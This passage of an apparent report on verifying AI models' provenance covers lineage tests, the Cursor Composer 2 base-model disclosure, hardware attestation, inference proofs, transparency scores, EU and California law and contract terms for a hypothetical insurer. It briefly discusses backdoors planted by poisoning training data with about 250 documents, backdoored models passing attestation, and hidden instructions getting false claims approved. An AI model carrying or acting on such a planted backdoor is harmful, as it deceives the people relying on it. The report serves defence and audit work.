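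Some lineage tests need only replies from the suspected child, so the insurer could use them on its hosted model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that one such test found 146 of 160 related pairs (91.25%) and wrongly linked only one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test in *Stemma* (2026) needs word probabilities from the possible parent but only text from the suspected child, and assumes that the provider has not altered the model or its filters to evade the test.

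The results are also only as reliable as the records of model ancestry used to check them. *modelDNA* (2026), another tool for comparing weights, takes its correct answers from publishers' technical reports and release notes. It doesn't use Hugging Face's "base model" tags for this because it is meant to find errors in them.

### The undisclosed base of Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program on their own computer. The requests contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

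Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and one of its founders said not mentioning it had been a mistake. An employee said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5 as the base and says Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on internal tests.

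Fynn discovered the base only because of a carelessly chosen name. The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. Customers use Composer 2 as a hosted service, so they could not have compared its weights with Kimi's. A black-box lineage test might have worked, but someone would first have had to suspect that Kimi was the base.

Nothing suggests that the Kimi base was unsafe. But if nobody had spotted the name, a customer who learned of a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to test Composer 2 for it.

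### Hardware that signs for the model it is running

The substitution tests described earlier compare a hosted model's replies with a reference, but trusted hardware can give more direct evidence. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change what happens inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says the hardware also disables debugging tools inside this area and can produce a signed document showing that it is running the expected code.

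For a large language model, both the main processor and the graphics chip need this protection. Phala, which sells the service, says in *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* that the main processor's report covers the software that starts the machine, the operating system and the application. The graphics chip reports its firmware version and whether it started securely. These measurements do not automatically include the model's weights, so the provider has to add them to the report. Fortanix, another vendor, says its measurement covers the model's weights and configuration.

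A customer's program would then do the following:

1. Request a fresh report and check that its signature traces back to the chip maker.
2. Compare the measurements with the values it expects for the software and the model.
3. Encrypt the request with a key that only the attested environment holds, so that another server cannot read or answer it.

The comparison with expected values is the hardest part for a closed model. If Provider B ran an open-weight model, the insurer could hash the public weights itself and check that they were the ones in use. For LetterModel, the expected hash can come only from Provider B. A match would usefully show that the model had not changed since the insurer tested it, but not how Provider B made it.

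The AI company Cohere offers attestation for its Model Vault Encrypted service, so customers can check a deployment before sending any data. Software on the customer's side evaluates the attestation report for one type of processor, and Intel's own service evaluates it for the other. Phala also offers attested models, through OpenRouter.

Estimates of how much confidential computing slows models down vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput (text processed per second) on NVIDIA's H100 chips, with smaller losses for larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21% longer with one model and 27% to 30% longer with another. For the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on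 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that a well-configured system lost only 1% to 3% of its throughput, but one with standard settings lost 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be useful.

Checking the report itself takes little time. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for this kind of service, checking added an average of a few milliseconds per request when the customer's program reused a recent check.

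The customer still has to trust the chip makers. The graphics chip's protection depends on the main processor's, and Intel's verification service normally sends the graphics chip's evidence to NVIDIA to check, although it can use a local verifier instead. If someone extracted a signing key from a chip, or found a flaw in its isolation, they could produce convincing reports for a different model. The hardware also doesn't test the model's behaviour, so a backdoored model gets a valid report as long as its hash is the expected one.

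### Proofs that do not depend on the chip

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that a model with those weights produced the reply from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a provider that used a different model could not feasibly produce a valid proof.

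The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the amount of computation they need. A language model does billions of arithmetic operations for every token, and the provider has to do extra cryptographic work to prove that the model did them correctly. Producing the proof therefore takes far more computation than producing the reply. The commercial services described above all use trusted hardware instead.

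Cheaper methods combine the two ideas. In VeriAttn, a system by Lan, Tan and colleagues (2026), an ordinary graphics chip does most of the heavy calculation and a small trusted environment checks the results. This can save time because checking a calculation is often easier than doing it. Suppose a chip claims that multiplying two large square matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The checker can pick a random vector $v$ and test whether

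$$A(Bv) = Cv.$$

If $C$ is wrong, the two sides will probably differ. For matrices with $n$ rows, the check takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, compared with $n^3$ for calculating $C$ the usual way. When $n$ is 3,000, the check needs about a thousandth as many multiplications. The customer still has to trust the small environment, so the check is weaker than a purely cryptographic proof.

A proof for each reply could also show which model had drafted one of the insurer's letters if a customer disputed it a year later. A hardware report describes an environment and does not by itself accompany every answer. In a draft proposal for an internet standard, Sharif writes that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data.

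### What each technique can detect

The insurer could start with the model on its own disk. It can sign ClaimsReader after testing it, have its server check the signature before loading the model, and run a lineage test on ScanReader. Evidence about LetterModel depends on whether Provider B offers attestation. None of these techniques can show that a model's training data was clean, so the insurer would still have to test for backdoors.

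| Technique | File tampering | Model substitution | False lineage | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the whole release | Detects changes after signing | Detects a swapped download; no use for a hosted model | No | No |
| SLSA or in-toto statement | Detects changes after the statement | Detects a swapped download | Yes, if whoever made the statement is honest and nobody has compromised their systems | No, but can show which models used a dataset |
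| Exact rebuild of a conversion | Detects changes made during conversion | No | Confirms which weights a quantised copy came from | No |
| Lineage test on weights | No | Detects a swap for an unrelated model | Yes, but may not show direction or version | No |
| Black-box lineage test | No | May detect a swap for an unrelated model | Often, if the tester has the right candidate | No |
| Trusted hardware running the model | Yes, if it measures the weights | Yes, if the customer knows the expected hash | No | No |
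| Cryptographic proof of inference | Yes, if the weights no longer match the commitment | Yes, for each reply | No | No |

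## What developers disclose, what the law requires and the case for secrecy

Most of these techniques need something from the developer, such as a signature, an expected hash or the true name of a base model. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose. Wan and colleagues published the latest edition in December 2025.

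### The fall from 58 to 41

The Index scores each company and its main model on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each adequate public answer. In 2025 it covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

AI companies probably did become less transparent, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) infers from the fall, but by less than 17 points. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, making several stricter. For example, a vague description of what a model can do used to earn a point, but now a company has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

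The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Without them, the overall average would have been 49. The nine companies that appeared in both editions lost only five or six points on average, though IBM gained 31 and Mistral lost 37.

A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into reporting. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, and these scored on average about half as much as the companies' own reports. Some of those six might have disclosed more if they had written their own, but this makes little difference to customers, who can't use unpublished information.

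In some cases, companies stopped disclosing information they had previously made public. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it had no public versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service still labelled each model with a lifecycle stage. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.

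### What a security tester can find out

The table shows results for some indicators that matter to the insurer's testers. Many of the 100 indicators, such as those on water use and organisation charts, are irrelevant to them.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A change log | 13 |
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| The models from which its main model derives | 7 |
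| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Measurements of how well its safety training works | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Enough detail to replicate the training data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Nearly every company published capability scores, which help sell a model, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

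The perfect result on the change-log indicator means only that the logs exist. They may not list every change, so the insurer still needs its own change detector. At least six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no public protocol for naming and retiring versions.

A company earned the point for a bug bounty only if it had a public programme that covered the model itself. IBM and OpenAI earned it, but Anthropic missed it because it left out key terms of its bounty. The seven indicators for monitoring after release also cover safe harbours, incident reporting and how to report a flaw. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven, so someone who found a serious flaw in one of their models might not know where to send it.

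### Open weights without documentation

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of the models that the Index examined, yet they averaged 30 points, while Writer, which did not release its model's weights, scored 72. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned one of the five points for properties of the training data, by stating how large the data was.

The five open-weight developers scored 50 on average, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones. But that lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, because the other three scored below the closed average.

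Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fuller disclosure is possible. According to the same report, a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code. The Index leaves out projects like this one because it scores only companies.

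An insurer choosing a model to download should therefore check the documentation separately.

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act gives the insurer a legal claim to the documentation that developers prepare for companies building on their models, even if the finished system is only for internal use. Annex XII sets the minimum:

- the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence
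- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software and tools needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected it

The annex does not mention test results, known flaws, filters or train-test overlap. Developers have to keep the documentation up to date, so a new model should come with a new description, but they could leave out a change in precision.

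Article 53 also requires the documentation to give customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The insurer could argue that this covers robustness results, but the same provision protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Developers that signed the voluntary code of practice have agreed to provide further information on request if customers need it to gain that understanding, normally within 14 days. By late 2025, seven of the Index's 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it.

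The insurer should therefore get a decent description of LetterModel, its hosted model, but not much evidence. It is entitled to even less for OpenBase-8B, the model it downloaded. Annex XII does not apply when a developer publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is among the most powerful, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. OpenBase-8B's developer would still have to publish a summary of its training data. The official template covers the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains, or fewer domains for small companies. The insurer might learn that the developer had scraped a site that hosts test questions, but not whether the training data included those pages.

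The stranger who turned OpenBase-8B into ScanReader probably has no legal duty to the insurer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on scanned documents would use far less.

Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

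### High-risk systems and the new dates

Two other articles would help a tester more, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires such a system to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, its maker has to include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained parts and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 25(4) requires the system's maker and its suppliers to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless they are supplying general-purpose models.

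The claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists insurance as a high-risk area, but the Act's own entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not repair claims.

If the insurer built a system to price health cover, both articles would eventually apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published in July 2026, moved the date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cooley explains that the dates moved mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expand the AI Office's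 enforcement role.

Until December 2027, even the maker of a high-risk system has no right to a supplier agreement under Article 25(4). To test properly before then, it has to negotiate access or do without. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, makes the broader point that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the model.

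### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. They can keep it in their technical files and show it only to the authorities, so customers have no right to a copy. The Act also requires less than CISA's minimum, which includes transitive dependencies. An SBOM that complies with the Act might therefore omit ImageParse, which came in through ServeFast.

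The rules on reporting flaws have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and more detail within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users. These duties do not apply if nobody is known to be exploiting the flaw, but from December 2027 manufacturers will also have to publish information about flaws they have fixed.

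An insurer that bought its serving software from a company would benefit from these rules. But ServeFast is a free open-source project, and the Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Organisations that support such software over the long term have lighter duties.

The hosted model mostly falls outside the Act, which covers online processing only when it is part of a product that cannot work without it. A model sold as a stand-alone online service is not covered. Cloud providers must report significant incidents under a separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, but a flaw that a provider finds and fixes before anyone exploits it does not normally count as one. The insurer would therefore still depend on the voluntary cloud bulletins described earlier.

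### California's SB 53

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, records that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. With each new model, they must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

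Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law is aimed at very large harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A hidden instruction that gets a false repair claim approved falls far below that threshold.

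SB 53 therefore gives the insurer a basic description of some hosted models and a little information about their most extreme risks. It doesn't require a change log, overlap figures or a list of software components. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

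A developer may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The same provision would be useful in other documents, such as model cards, where readers often can't tell that something is missing.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons for withholding information. A trade secret loses its value once competitors know it, and competitors can work out how a model was built by combining facts that look harmless individually. Google told the Index's researchers that figures for computing power and parameters could reveal its approach when combined with details of the architecture and training data. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators.

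Limiting disclosure to customers may not solve this. A large provider has thousands of business customers, some of which also build models, and it can't easily trace a leak from a document they have all received.

Disclosing training data also carries a legal risk. Wan and colleagues cite continuing copyright lawsuits as a reason for developers to stay quiet, and mention that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of them, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A developer that lists its sources gives possible claimants evidence that less open competitors withhold, so even a company that would like to be open has reason to wait until everyone must disclose. A confidentiality agreement offers only partial protection, because a court can order a company to hand over confidential documents.

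Disclosure can also help attackers. Google cites data poisoning as a reason not to describe how it gets its training data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. An attacker who knew which sites a developer collects text from and how it filters that text would have a better idea of where to put such documents and how to disguise them.

Hiding a defence's design can help too. Nasr and colleagues tested one defence with its design both hidden and disclosed, and hiding it raised the share of attacks that failed from 5% to 24%. A provider facing thousands of attacks a day would be reluctant to give up that protection. Releasing weights carries a further risk, because a developer can't recall or repair copies already downloaded.

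### Does security need a hidden design?

The usual reply to the case for secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and an army can replace a key much faster than a cipher. Modern encryption standards follow this principle. Their designs are public, and specialists spend years trying to break them.

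This only partly applies to AI. A language model has no short key that its owner can change after a leak, and nobody knows how to build a model that resists an attacker who knows everything about it. Publishing a weak filter's design won't make the filter strong, at least not soon.

But the figures from Nasr and colleagues also show that secrecy achieved little, since an attacker who knew nothing about the design still succeeded about three times in four. Secrecy can be a sensible extra layer while a developer looks for a better defence, as long as it doesn't hide how badly the current one works.

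Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing this level of detail does little or no harm to security. This is a judgement, because the Index does not track attacks and so cannot show whether companies that disclose more are attacked more often.

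### Limiting what is disclosed, and to whom

Much of the information the insurer needs would be of little use to a competitor. A competitor could not learn how to train a rival model from the date an endpoint changed, the precision of the model behind it, the period when a flaw was open, or the percentage of a public test that appeared in the training data. A high percentage would embarrass the developer, but that is not a good reason to hide it.

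The full training data is both commercially valuable and useful for finding planted behaviour, so it makes sense to give access to auditors instead of the public. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to let outside parties such as auditors see its training data.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do the same. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more on a model has more to lose if others copy it.

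IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which ask more questions than consumers do. The four companies in the Index that focus on business customers averaged 68, more than twice the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. This fits the idea that buyers get more information when they insist on it, although Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

None of this removes a developer's copyright problem. A rule that binds every developer at least removes the disadvantage of disclosing first, and the EU's training-data summary is a cautious step toward such a rule. The developer's legal risk is also a poor reason for customers to accept silence, since those who depend on a model could be affected if a court restricted the model's use.

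On balance, developers have a good case for withholding complete datasets, training methods and the details of live filters from the public, but a much weaker one for hiding version changes, overlap figures and flaws they have already fixed.

### From public to private disclosure

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure to selected recipients. The non-profit, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations for the report.

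The laws above fit that description. The AI Office can see a model's test results, ENISA gets early warning of exploited flaws, and California receives reports of safety incidents. A regulator that can keep information confidential may learn far more than any company would publish. It can also compare developers and order one to fix a problem.

However, the insurer benefits only if the regulator acts or passes information on. Outside researchers also lose the chance to catch mistakes. The first GPT-4 drift study was public, so critics could point out that it had tested only prime numbers. If it had gone privately to a regulator, the flaw might have gone unnoticed.

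Partnership on AI found that the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. The organisations with the best practices had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress. Some providers voluntarily share security incidents, privately or publicly, which helps detect threats faster, according to the report. The report is mainly about effects on society, so it can't show whether a provider's customers get enough technical detail.

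### What a contract can secure

An insurer can try to get information by contract when the provider doesn't publish it and the law doesn't require its disclosure. European insurers are in a better position than most customers because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has regulated their contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. Every contract must describe the service and its expected quality, and require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service.

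If the service supports a critical or important function, DORA also requires the contract to give the insurer rights of access, inspection and audit, and requires the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect its service. The insurer has to decide whether drafting letters about disputed claims counts as such a function. It probably would if the insurer couldn't handle claims without the model.

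DORA was not written for language models and does not mention weights, precision or system prompts, so the insurer has to add those itself. The table lists suggested terms, and its time limits are only examples.

| Term | What it gives the insurer | How to check that the provider complies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of changes to weights, precision, system prompt or filters, with the old version available meanwhile | Time to repeat its tests | Run a change detector every day |
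| Permission for agreed attack tests, and a contact who can lift automatic blocks | Robustness tests without losing its account | Run a small test first |
| Notice of serious flaws in the service, with start and fix dates, even if customers need not act | The right period to search in its logs | Compare with public bulletins |
| An answer within two working days on whether the service uses a named component | A way to fill in the "Unknown" row of its bill of materials | Difficult without an audit |
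| Measured train-test overlap for every benchmark in the sales material | A better reading of the scores | Compare with results on its own unpublished claims |
| Any outside audit report, with the auditor's access and methods | A basis for judging the conclusion | Ask the auditor |

A promise is worth more if the insurer can detect when the provider breaks it. Notice of changes is therefore a good term to negotiate for, since daily monitoring can detect unannounced changes and costs very little. A promise to report every flaw is harder to enforce, because the insurer may never discover a flaw that the provider doesn't report. The insurer can also ask for compensation, but that wouldn't undo a leak of its customers' claims.

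Many insurers are too small to negotiate and will have to accept standard terms, but they could compare those terms before choosing a provider. They could also ask for the same clause as other insurers, which is less work for a provider than drafting one for each customer. A provider can't guarantee a fact it doesn't know, such as whether someone planted 250 documents in its training data, but it can promise to describe the checks it made.

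A contract also needs another party to sign it, and the insurer's only agreement with the stranger who published ScanReader is the licence on the download page. The insurer could look for a similar model from a company willing to answer questions, or it could go back to OpenBase-8B and fine-tune it for scanned documents itself, which would cost more but leave one fewer unknown in the model's history.
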